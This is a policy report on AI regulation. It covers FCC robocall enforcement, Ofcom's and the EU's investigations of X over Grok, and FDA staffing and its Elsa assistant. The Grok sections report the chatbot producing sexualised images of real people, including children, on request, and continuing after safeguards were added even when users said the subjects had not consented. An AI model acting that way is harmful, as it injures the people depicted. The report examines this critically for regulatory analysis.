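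The court ruled against them 8 to 1, holding that an FCC fine does not oblige anyone to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the recipient can wait for the Justice Department to sue. A jury then considers the case afresh, giving no weight to the FCC's findings. The fine accrues no interest in the meantime, and the FCC may not hold it against the recipient in other proceedings while it is unpaid.

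The ruling preserved the FCC's power to issue fines but made refusing to pay look less risky. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) notes that the Justice Department now has more influence over whether a fine has any effect. The department has its own priorities and may decline to sue. A large carrier may still pay to protect its reputation and its relations with its main regulator, but a consultant who needs nothing from the FCC has much less reason to pay.

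New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. He had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply to the primary, which he called a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not authorised its date. He also testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

In November 2025, in a lawsuit brought by the League of Women Voters, a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay three voters $7,500 each and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer had not appeared in court and said he would not pay. Lingo's $1 million settlement seems to be the only financial penalty in the affair that has produced any money.

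### How much weight courts give the FCC's reading

Courts have also become less willing to defer to the FCC on what the 1991 Act means. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule that would have required consumers to consent to each seller separately. It held that the FCC had gone beyond the ordinary meaning of consent. That June the Supreme Court ruled in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over advertising faxes, that trial courts should consider the FCC's interpretation of the Act with respect but need not follow it. Judges have since disagreed about whether a text message counts as a telephone call under one part of the Act.

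A defendant could therefore ask a court to reject the February 2024 ruling on AI voices. The challenge would probably fail in a case like Kramer's, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The outcome is harder to predict for software that only softens a live caller's accent.

### Disclosure rules and the political calls petition

In 2024 the FCC proposed two further rules. One would have required callers and texters to disclose their use of AI, and to announce any AI-generated voice at the start of a call. The other would have required political campaigns to disclose AI-generated content in television and radio advertisements, but not in advertisements on social media, which the FCC does not regulate.

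The FCC does not appear to have adopted either rule. Its leadership changed in January 2025, and Insurance Journal reported that the agency had since shown signs of loosening regulation. Disclosure rules would have helped people recognise AI used by campaigns that obey the law, but would have done little to stop Kramer, who was already hiding the source of his calls.

The FCC is considering whether to relax the consent rule. Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the agency to let political callers use AI or prerecorded voices on calls to mobile phones without consent. Each caller could make three calls in 30 days and would have to stop within 10 days of a request. The group argues that political speech deserves at least as much protection as parcel delivery messages, which callers may already send without consent in some cases. It also says the change would help campaigns reach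 voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, objects that the limit does little to reduce calls when many campaigns and committees could call the same person. If 20 groups each used their full allowance, a voter could receive 60 calls in a month. A group could also keep calling a voter until the election if the voter's request to stop came less than 10 days before it.

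Displaying a false number with intent to deceive, as Kramer did, would remain illegal under the change. But the change would remove the simplest argument against a misleading AI call from a genuine number, that the recipient had not consented. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the petition as still pending on 20 October 2026, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled on it since.

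### State AI laws and authority over developers

The Trump administration has also tried to use the FCC against state AI laws. In its AI action plan of July 2025, it told the agency to assess whether these laws interfered with the agency's work. In September the FCC asked about this in an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the FCC to start a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, told Congress that the agency would do so and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a standard by early December 2026.

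Supporters of FCC action against state AI laws rely mainly on section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the agency override state laws that prevent a company from providing telecommunications services. Carriers increasingly use AI to run their networks and detect fraud. Industry groups told the FCC that state limits on AI could interfere with telecommunications services, PYMNTS reported. A nationwide carrier could face 50 sets of requirements for the same fraud detection system.

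Opponents reply that section 253 protects telecommunications services, and that an AI model is not one. In a joint filing, 23 state attorneys general listed state laws on issues such as AI-set rents, consumer scams and automated decisions, and argued that none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks" (Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*). The privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that Congress never gave the FCC power to override state AI laws. EPIC was still contesting federal attempts to override them in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

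Court decisions mostly favour the opponents. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not make television manufacturers install copy-protection technology, because its authority did not cover what a device does after receiving a broadcast. In 2019 the same court held that the FCC cannot override state law in an area it has no authority to regulate. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reports that the Congressional Research Service reached a similar view on AI in May 2025. The FCC's best case would be against a state law that stopped carriers from using AI to block illegal calls. A law on how landlords use AI to set rents has no comparable connection to telephone service.

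The same limit applies to regulating AI developers directly. The FCC took no action against ElevenLabs in the Kramer order, and its calling rules apply to those who make or carry calls. However, it has long held that a company can be responsible for a call it did not physically place if it was closely enough involved. A company whose software only produces a recording would probably not meet that test. A developer whose AI agent chose the numbers, placed the calls and spoke to the people who answered might be liable as a caller, even though the FCC has no general authority over the developer's model.

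## Ofcom, online platforms and the Grok investigation

Like the FCC, the UK's communications regulator Ofcom has limited authority over AI developers. In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs. Ofcom could investigate X over the images that appeared on the network, but it could not investigate xAI, Grok's developer, over illegal images that people made with the separate Grok service.

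### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services on which users can see one another's posts, to search engines and to sites that publish pornography. The main duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on protecting children in July 2025. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

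A service must first assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content, such as terrorist material or child sexual abuse images. The Act requires it to consider its algorithms and how quickly and widely content can spread. For example, a video app's recommender system, which uses ML to pick what each user sees next, might tend to follow one extremist video with several more. The app must treat this as a risk even if its staff promptly remove every illegal video that users report. Services that children are likely to use need a second assessment, which covers pornography and other content that is legal but harmful to children. A service must also update its assessments before it makes a significant change, such as adding an image generator.

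The service then has to take proportionate steps to reduce the risks. Ofcom's codes of practice list suitable measures, and a service that follows them counts as complying. A service can use other measures if it records how they meet the duty. Under the codes, riskier services should design their recommender systems to keep harmful content out of children's feeds. Some services that test changes to a recommender system should also measure whether the new version would expose users to more illegal content. As with bank models, the company does the testing and the regulator can ask for the results.

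New measures take time because Ofcom has to consult on them and send them to a minister before they go to Parliament. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the latest draft in *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) on 16 November.

Companies must answer Ofcom's information requests accurately, completely and on time. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a request.

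The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with revenue above £180 million, so one with £5 billion could be fined up to £500 million. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. The court may make such an order only if it is a proportionate way to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

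### When the Act covers a chatbot

The Act does not mention chatbots as a category. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that a chatbot falls outside the Act altogether only if it meets three conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026) notes that the Online Safety Act treats AI content that users share the same way as content made by people. The Act covers the Grok account on X because users could ask it for an image in a public post, and everyone who saw the post could see the result. It would not normally cover a homework chatbot that answers only from its own model and has no way to share the answers.

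The Act may not cover everything a chatbot produces, even when it covers the chatbot itself. The table shows how the duties change for a fake nude picture of a real person.

| What happens | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| The Grok account on X makes the picture and it appears in a post | X must assess and reduce the risk of such posts, and remove them quickly once it knows about them |
| A chatbot makes the picture privately, without searching the web, and users cannot share it there | None over the illegal image; if the picture is pornographic, the chatbot's provider must keep children out with age checks |
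| The user saves that private picture and uploads it to a social network | The social network has the same duties as X in the first row; the chatbot's provider still has none over the illegal image |

The person in the picture may be harmed in all three cases, but the Act requires a company to prevent the illegal image only when other people can encounter it through a service. Under criminal law, sharing such a picture without consent was already an offence, and since 6 February 2026 creating or requesting one has also been an offence. A user can therefore commit a crime with a chatbot whose provider has no duty under the Act to prevent it.

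### The Grok investigation

In late 2025, X users found that Grok would turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images that spread on X were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of Grok's images.

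Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect UK users. X replied by the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, taken appropriate steps to keep illegal images off the network, removed them quickly and used effective age checks for pornography.

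By 15 January, ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, X had told the regulator that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Regulators and politicians elsewhere were also putting pressure on the company. The measures do not seem to have worked fully. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people in them had not consented. Ofcom continued its investigation because the new measures did not settle whether X had already broken the law.

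On 3 February Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by xAI's standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rule on age checks for pornography, but it does not appear to have opened a case. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, began investigating X and xAI the same day. Data protection law applies to the use of people's photographs whether or not anyone shares the result, so its investigation also covers how xAI developed Grok.

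Ofcom sent X binding information requests in the week after it opened the case. In February and March, its researchers also used Ofcom-controlled accounts to record how X and Grok worked, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that "until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what Grok did with nudification, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). X did not need Ofcom's permission to add image editing to its chatbot. It had to assess the risk itself, and Ofcom would normally see that assessment only if it asked for it.

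Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography under certain conditions. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then narrowed the case on 14 October to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside X's duties towards children without deciding whether X had met them.

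The News International described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had complied, but Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice, which sets out what it thinks a company did wrong. X would then have a right to reply before Ofcom reached a final decision, so a final decision before 2027 is unlikely. Ofcom promised a further update in 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December.

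Ofcom should find it fairly easy to establish whether X changed Grok significantly without first updating its risk assessment, because the dates on X's own documents would show it and nobody would have to study the model. It is harder to decide whether X's safeguards were proportionate. X could argue that it acted within days of learning about the problem. Ofcom could reply that anyone releasing a tool that edits photographs of people should expect some users to ask for nude images.

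Ofcom got faster results from X by negotiating over a different problem. In May 2026 X agreed to review UK users' reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly and to send Ofcom performance data every three months for a year (Ofcom, 2026). The first data showed that X had met its targets, according to The News International, but Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled this content. Speed targets are easy to check, but a company can meet them and still make poor decisions about what to remove.

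### Companion chatbots and "nudify" sites

Ofcom has also used the rules on pornography against smaller AI services. On 15 January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi, whose site joi.com offers AI characters as companions (Ofcom 2026). Sites that allow pornography must use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom is examining whether Novi did and, according to Katten, whether the company assessed how likely children were to use the site. In late 2025 the service had nearly 6.5 million users a month, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK (SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026)). Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) lists the case as open, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced an outcome.

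In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to use effective age checks on Undress.cc, a "nudify" site that uses AI to make people in photographs look naked. When setting the amount, Ofcom took into account that the company had made the site unavailable to UK users. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reports a further £5,000 fine for not answering information requests.

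Ofcom fined Itai Tech for letting children reach pornography, not for letting adults make fake nude pictures of other people. The company could have complied by checking that every customer was over 18, but that would not have protected the people in the photographs. The site's withdrawal from the UK probably protected more people than the fine did, though people who disguise their location may still be able to use it.

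### Unpaid fines and the powers Ofcom wants

Ofcom has had trouble collecting its fines. Its head of online safety told a House of Lords committee on 6 October 2026 that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and they had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*).

Most of the early cases involved small services based abroad. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find the company's owners and property in another country, whose courts may not recognise a British judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places that require them to disclose little. Griffiths thinks large companies are more likely to pay.

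An unpaid fine can still change what a company does. Ofcom fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million, with daily penalties building up while the breaches continued. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* records that the company missed the deadline for paying the main penalties but introduced age checks on all 18 sites under investigation. Adding the checks stopped the daily penalties, while ignoring the fine apparently had little immediate consequence.

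Griffiths suggested several ways to strengthen Ofcom's power to have services blocked or cut off from payments:

- Ofcom could seek an order against a service that is no longer breaking the rules but could easily start again, such as one that has temporarily blocked UK users.
- It could seek an order solely because a company has not paid a fine.
- It could get an urgent interim order on reasonable suspicion of a breach, if there is a risk of serious harm. At present it needs about as much evidence as for a full order.
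- An order could extend to copies of a blocked site without another court hearing.

All of these would still go through a court, which Griffiths acknowledged is not particularly fast. The letter therefore also raised the idea of letting Ofcom itself order a service to take interim action in urgent cases. This power would have mattered most in the Grok case, where Ofcom might have ordered X in January to turn off image editing for UK users during the investigation, instead of waiting for the company to act. A regulator with this power could shut down a lawful feature on incomplete evidence, so companies would need a quick way to appeal.

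### The plan to cover more chatbots

The gap in the Act matters because chatbots are now widely used. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults also use them, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services. On 8 December the government began a seven-week consultation on how to use this power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap in the law, and propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee.

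The consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and act to reduce that risk, and they would face the same maximum fines as other services. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). Until the regulations take effect, xAI's standalone service has no more duty to prevent illegal images than it had in January 2026.

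Ofcom will not be able to copy the existing codes for chatbots, because much of their content depends on other people seeing a post, reporting it and having it removed. A chatbot's answer goes privately to one person, who may have asked for the illegal content. The provider has to prevent the harm before the answer appears, by training the model to refuse, checking its output with a second system and testing both with the kinds of request people are likely to make. Ofcom would then have to judge whether the provider's tests were good enough, much as the FDA does with device makers.

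The government also has to decide how broadly to define the new category. A broad definition could include a shop's customer service assistant, which poses little risk, while a narrow one could leave out a new product that works slightly differently, which is how the present gap arose. The plan concentrates on illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime, so the plan would cover a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, but it might not cover one that gives a child dangerous dieting advice.

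### The European Union's cases

The EU's Digital Services Act places a similar duty on very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and publish reports on this every year. The European Commission supervises them directly and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission opened proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom. This prevented national regulators in the EU from taking their own action over the same suspected breaches, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The case was still undecided on 3 December.

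Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok. X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it thought its controls were adequate. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it, and wants the Commission to rule that platforms must assess services they have built into their own. The argument is persuasive for the Grok account on X, where the chatbot's images appeared in ordinary posts. It is less clear how far the duty extends to a separate Grok app.

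The Commission has applied the same duties to recommender systems. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok features such as endless scrolling broke the law by encouraging compulsive use. In November it made a second preliminary finding, on the "For You" feed. The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, for example, the more of them the feed recommends, and the Commission considers that TikTok did not properly assess or reduce the harm (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

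The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023, helps the Commission with such cases. Its researchers test platforms' algorithms, for example by using simulated accounts to see what a feed recommends. The Commission can also order a very large platform to explain its algorithms and give access to them. The Commission does not appear to have published any test of Grok by the centre.

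These cases are slow too. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to issue preliminary findings about scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now read the evidence and reply before any final decision. The Commission has completed one case against X, fining it €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It approved X's plan for complying the following July (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

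An EU ban on AI nudification tools also took effect in early December 2026. The ban applies to the tool itself, whether or not other users can see the image. Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help much if regulators do not enforce the rules they already have. That criticism is fair in the case of Grok on X, which existing law covered, but a ban does help with private tools that the platform rules may not cover.

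### Objections from platforms and on free speech

Large platforms contest these laws in court and in public. Meta has sued Ofcom three times, according to Cheshire, who told MPs that one of Ofcom's two lawyers at a hearing that week was facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. TikTok called the Commission's February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The platforms fairly complain that duties to take "proportionate" or "reasonable" steps leave them unsure what is enough. The UK's codes reduce this uncertainty because a company that follows them is treated as complying.

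Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, accused the British government in January 2026 of looking for an excuse for censorship. Ofcom replies that it does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove, and judges only whether their systems for dealing with illegal content are suitable. This is only partly convincing. A company that could be fined 10% of its revenue has a reason to remove doubtful posts, and a regulator will more easily notice an illegal post left up than a lawful one taken down. The Act requires services to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression, but companies face a more obvious threat from the penalties for leaving illegal content online.

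The objection is much weaker for the Grok images than for, say, angry political posts that may or may not be illegal hate speech. It is a crime to possess a sexual image of a child or to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, whether or not the image is real. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from undressing people in photographs prevents very little legitimate speech.

A court order blocking X in the UK would cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Ofcom accepts this and has said it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely, because of their effect on free expression. It would need to show that less drastic measures were not enough, which would be difficult while X was answering its requests and changing its service.

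Some American companies deny that UK law applies to them. 4chan, a US message board that Ofcom fined in 2025 for not answering an information request, sued the regulator in Washington, D.C., arguing that its demands violated the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Ofcom says that any company serving people in the UK must follow UK law there, and that it does not ask companies to restrict what people elsewhere can see. The US government has also pressed European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly, according to Vergnolle.

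Other critics think the laws have achieved too little. In November 2026 the chair of the Lords committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them took effect (Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)). Nine months is a short time for companies to redesign their products, and Cheshire told MPs that change would come in waves. But Ofcom has had its clearest successes with age checks on pornography sites, which do not affect what a recommender system shows a child on a mainstream social network.

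## Technical staff and tools inside the regulators

### What the work requires

Ofcom's researchers could test Grok by opening accounts on X and recording what happened. Most regulators rely more on evidence from the firm, so their staff need to read validation studies critically. For example, a device reviewer should notice when a test set contains a far larger share of positive scans than a hospital would see.

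Other tasks start with the firm's raw records. To investigate the Apple Card, New York's financial regulator needed people who could query data on hundreds of thousands of applicants. The CFPB's examiners had to be able to build alternatives to lenders' credit models.

Staff may also have to defend their results in court. If a dispute over an FCC fine reaches a jury, for example, the agency's witnesses may have to explain the evidence from the beginning and answer criticism from the other side's experts. An analyst who might testify therefore has to record the data and code behind each result so that another expert can reproduce it.

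Regulators have obtained technical skills in different ways. Ofcom expanded its workforce for online safety. Specialists from the SEC's Quantitative Analytics Unit worked on the Two Sigma case, while the FCC relied on an industry consortium to trace the New Hampshire calls. The CFPB has lost staff, leaving it with far fewer people to examine lenders' models.

### Job losses at the FDA

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed more than 1,000 FDA employees on probation. Federal employees are usually on probation for their first year or two, and sometimes after moving to a new post, and are easier to dismiss during that time. The agency's device centre, CDRH, had recently hired people to work on AI, so many of its specialists were on probation. Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* reports that the cuts included AI researchers and staff with doctorates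 who helped to evaluate imaging devices. Troy Tazbaz, who directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence, which supports reviews of digital devices, had also recently left.

The device makers' trade association AdvaMed estimated that the centre lost at least 180 of its roughly 2,000 staff that weekend. About a week later, the government began reversing some of the dismissals. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff*, the FDA aimed to rehire about 300 people across the agency. Two of the three people dismissed from its digital health office returned, as did some reviewers of AI imaging software.

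In April the government cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs, mostly outside the review teams at the device centre. One of the centre's hardest-hit offices trained employees. Many experienced people then retired early or found other work. Between September 2024 and January 2026 the FDA as a whole lost more than 4,400 people, or about 21% of its workforce, according to federal personnel data reported by MedTech Dive.

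The device centre had 2,260 employees in 2024, but it left the total out of its next annual report. MedTech Dive later filed a freedom of information request for the number and had not received it by July 2026. In August 2025 ProPublica estimated that the centre had lost about 22% of its staff. If that percentage applies to the 2024 total, about 500 people had gone and 1,760 remained. None of these figures shows how many AI specialists the centre has.

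The FDA publishes staff numbers for its drug and biologics centres, which had net losses of 1,093 and 224 people in the 2025 fiscal year (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). It could presumably do the same for its device centre.

### What the output figures miss

The device centre maintained its output in 2025, except for guidance. The table combines figures from the FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025) with 2024 figures from MedTech Dive.

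| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,260 | Not published; about 1,760 on ProPublica's estimate |
| Submissions received | 20,727 | 21,780 |
| Novel devices authorised | 120 | 124 |
| Guidance documents issued | 38 | 21 |

On these numbers, submissions per employee rose from about 9 to 12. This is only a rough measure of workload, because many employees do not review submissions and some submissions take much longer than others. The centre still reported being on track to meet its main review targets.

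The FDA measures several of those targets in "FDA days", which exclude the time an application spends waiting for the company. Suppose a reviewer works on a 510(k) application for 60 days, sends the company a letter listing the application's deficiencies, and takes another 25 days to decide once the company replies. The company might reply in 30 days if the letter is clear but need 80 if it is vague, so the whole process would last 115 days or 165. The FDA counts 85 days in both cases and meets its 90-day target.

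This may be happening to some extent. Philip Desjardins, a lawyer who works with device makers, told MedTech Dive that deficiency letters had become less detailed over the previous year. The investment bank BTIG found that 510(k) clearances took about 156 days on average in the first half of 2026, longer than in 2025. The draft of the next agreement between the FDA and industry sets a goal that starts at 128 days and falls to 112 by 2032. BTIG may have calculated its average differently, and the slowdown could have causes other than staff losses.

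Companies also complain about inconsistent advice. Son Nguyen, a former FDA employee who now advises companies, described new reviewers taking over applications and taking a more cautious view than their predecessors. In another case, the FDA advised a company on how to analyse its AI's performance, but changed its expectations about performance targets a year later. Such a change could force a company to repeat a study. These accounts come from lawyers and consultants, who are more likely to hear from dissatisfied companies than satisfied ones.

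AdvaMed's chief executive, Scott Whitaker, had predicted that losing the new AI staff would "dramatically slow review times" and leave non-experts making overly cautious decisions. Reviews did not slow dramatically in 2025, when the FDA authorised 335 AI devices, but Nguyen's account gives some support to Whitaker's second prediction.

Hurried reviewers could also make the opposite mistake and clear a device that does not work well. It is too early to see this in the figures, because more than half of the recall events in Lee and colleagues' study of AI devices came over a year after clearance.

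The centre issued 59 warning letters and 110 recall notices in 2025, both more than the year before. Some of the extra notices may be due to its programme of early recall alerts, which it extended to all types of device that year. Warning letters are also a poor measure of technical skill, because the FDA based its 2025 letters about AI health products mainly on advertising and company records.

In 2025, inspectors carried out about as many inspections of medical products as in earlier years, but fewer of them abroad. Rhonda Mecl, a former deputy director of device inspections, thought inspectors were working longer hours to make up for lost colleagues and might burn out. If so, the 2025 output figures partly reflect hours that staff cannot keep up.

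### Who pays for the reviewers

Device makers pay fees that fund part of the FDA's review work. Every five years the agency and the industry negotiate how much companies will pay and what the FDA will do in return, and Congress then has to pass the agreement into law. The FDA's authority to collect the current fees ends on 30 September 2027, according to its notice of a public meeting on the next agreement (FDA, 2026).

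In the current agreement, companies accepted higher fees in exchange for more than 500 new employees at the device centre. Since 2024, the centre has lost an estimated number of employees about equal to that planned increase. The hiring programme may have made the centre more vulnerable, because recent recruits were on probation when the dismissals began. Fees paid for many of those posts, so cutting them would have saved taxpayers little.

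The next agreement would bring in about $580 million a year from 2028 to 2032, roughly 1.5% above the current baseline. Overseas companies would pay more to register, while many American companies would pay the same or less. Instead of setting specific hiring targets, the draft would have the device centre report staff numbers for each office twice a year and new hires once a year (MedTech Dive).

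Industry representatives had asked for a commitment to keep funding the staff promised in the current agreement. The FDA agreed that both sides wanted it to hire many more reviewers, according to minutes of the talks reported by MedTech Dive. Mark Leahey, who leads the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, said net hiring for device reviews had fallen in recent years and companies had no way to get the figures. Regular reports would give companies those figures, but without a hiring target, they would find it harder to show that the FDA had broken a promise.

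Fees make the FDA less dependent on annual budgets, which helps when the government wants to cut spending. The government's 2026 budget proposal would have reduced the FDA's funding by about 4% to $6.8 billion and removed 1,940 staff salaries (Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*).

The main drawback is that companies negotiate over what matters most to them, usually how soon they can sell a product. All nine goals in the device centre's annual report concern the speed of reviews or of advice before an application, and none concerns how well devices work after sale. At a public meeting in August 2026, patient groups asked for more attention to safety after sale. Safety after sale is particularly important for ML devices because drift appears only once a device is in use.

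### Replacing experienced staff

The Department of Health and Human Services said in early 2026 that the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but on 25 March the federal jobs website listed only 13 FDA vacancies. By October the device centre's director, Michelle Tarver, was describing a "recruiting tear" (RAPS's *Tarver*). The FDA as a whole still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

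A new device reviewer needs about two to three years of training, according to Sean Boyd, a former head of the centre's Office of Regulatory Programs. Someone hired in October 2026 would therefore finish training between late 2028 and late 2029. New staff also need experienced colleagues to learn from, and one current reviewer told MedTech Dive that several divisions had lost all their team leaders to industry.

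Companies were recruiting FDA staff well before the cuts. An FDA official counted 634 departures from the agency in fiscal year 2023, including 184 to the private sector, 239 retirements and 105 transfers to other agencies (RAPS). The FDA can use nine pay authorities to recruit staff, including special hiring powers under the 21st Century Cures Act.

Better pay would probably help, but it would not replace the job security that once made government work attractive. Desjardins thought far fewer people would have left the device centre voluntarily if their jobs had seemed safe. Staff looking for other work can also slow reviews before they leave, because FDA rules require them to withdraw from some reviews while they search. Senator Amy Klobuchar linked this to a ten-year low in approvals of high-risk devices, with nine in the first quarter of 2025 (RAPS). One quarter is weak evidence, since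 the number of approvals can vary by chance.

Robert Califf, who led the FDA under two presidents, argues in *Fixing Humpty Dumpty* (2026) that the government should design a better personnel system rather than simply restore the old one, which already had significant deficiencies before the cuts.

The device centre also gets outside help. It takes part in 17 "collaborative communities", in which companies, clinicians, patients and others work on shared problems. One of these communities covers robotics and surgical AI. The centre's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health devices. The centre has also worked with foreign regulators through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum on documents about good machine learning practice.

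Outside experts can suggest a better test or warn of a risk that reviewers have missed, and a good standard saves each reviewer from inventing one. But these experts do not decide applications, and many have ties to companies that would benefit from a particular answer, so the centre still needs its own staff to judge the advice.

### How the FDA uses AI

The FDA launched Elsa, a generative AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025. Elsa can summarise reports of harm, compare product labels, help review trial plans, suggest which sites to inspect first, and write code. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini.

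FDA staff gave mixed early accounts of Elsa, the agency's AI tool. In *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), some called it accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers. CNN spoke to six current and former employees the following month. Gizmodo reported that three had found Elsa useful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it invented studies. *FDA's AI Tool for Drug Approval Faces Accuracy Concerns* (NBC Palm Springs, 2025) reported that it also could not open many of the documents reviewers needed. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem of invented studies and compared Elsa with other large language models (The Decoder, *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*).

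The device centre was testing its own tool, CDRH-GPT, at about the same time. Two people familiar with the tool told NBC News that it had trouble with basic functions such as uploading documents, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA AI tool slow to overcome shortcomings*.

These reports are a poor guide to the present system. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and combined more than 40 sources of applications and other records into a platform called HALO. The agency has begun connecting the two so staff can search its records through Elsa without uploading each file (FDA). A reviewer could, for example, look up a device's predicates, trial results and adverse event reports together, which should save time and may reveal connections they would miss when searching separate systems.

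More FDA staff now use AI. In December 2025 the FDA said that more than 70% of its staff used Elsa voluntarily (FDA). In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that over 90% of FDA reviewers used AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells. Widespread use suggests that staff find the tools convenient, but it does not show that the answers are right, particularly if staff mostly use the tools for meeting notes. The FDA does not appear to have published an error rate for Elsa.

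Even a low error rate can leave a reviewer with a lot of checking. Suppose Elsa writes a summary that cites 40 studies, and each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong citation is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The reviewer has to check all 40 to find any errors, which takes two hours at three minutes each. Elsa therefore saves time only if finding and summarising the studies by hand would have taken more than two hours.

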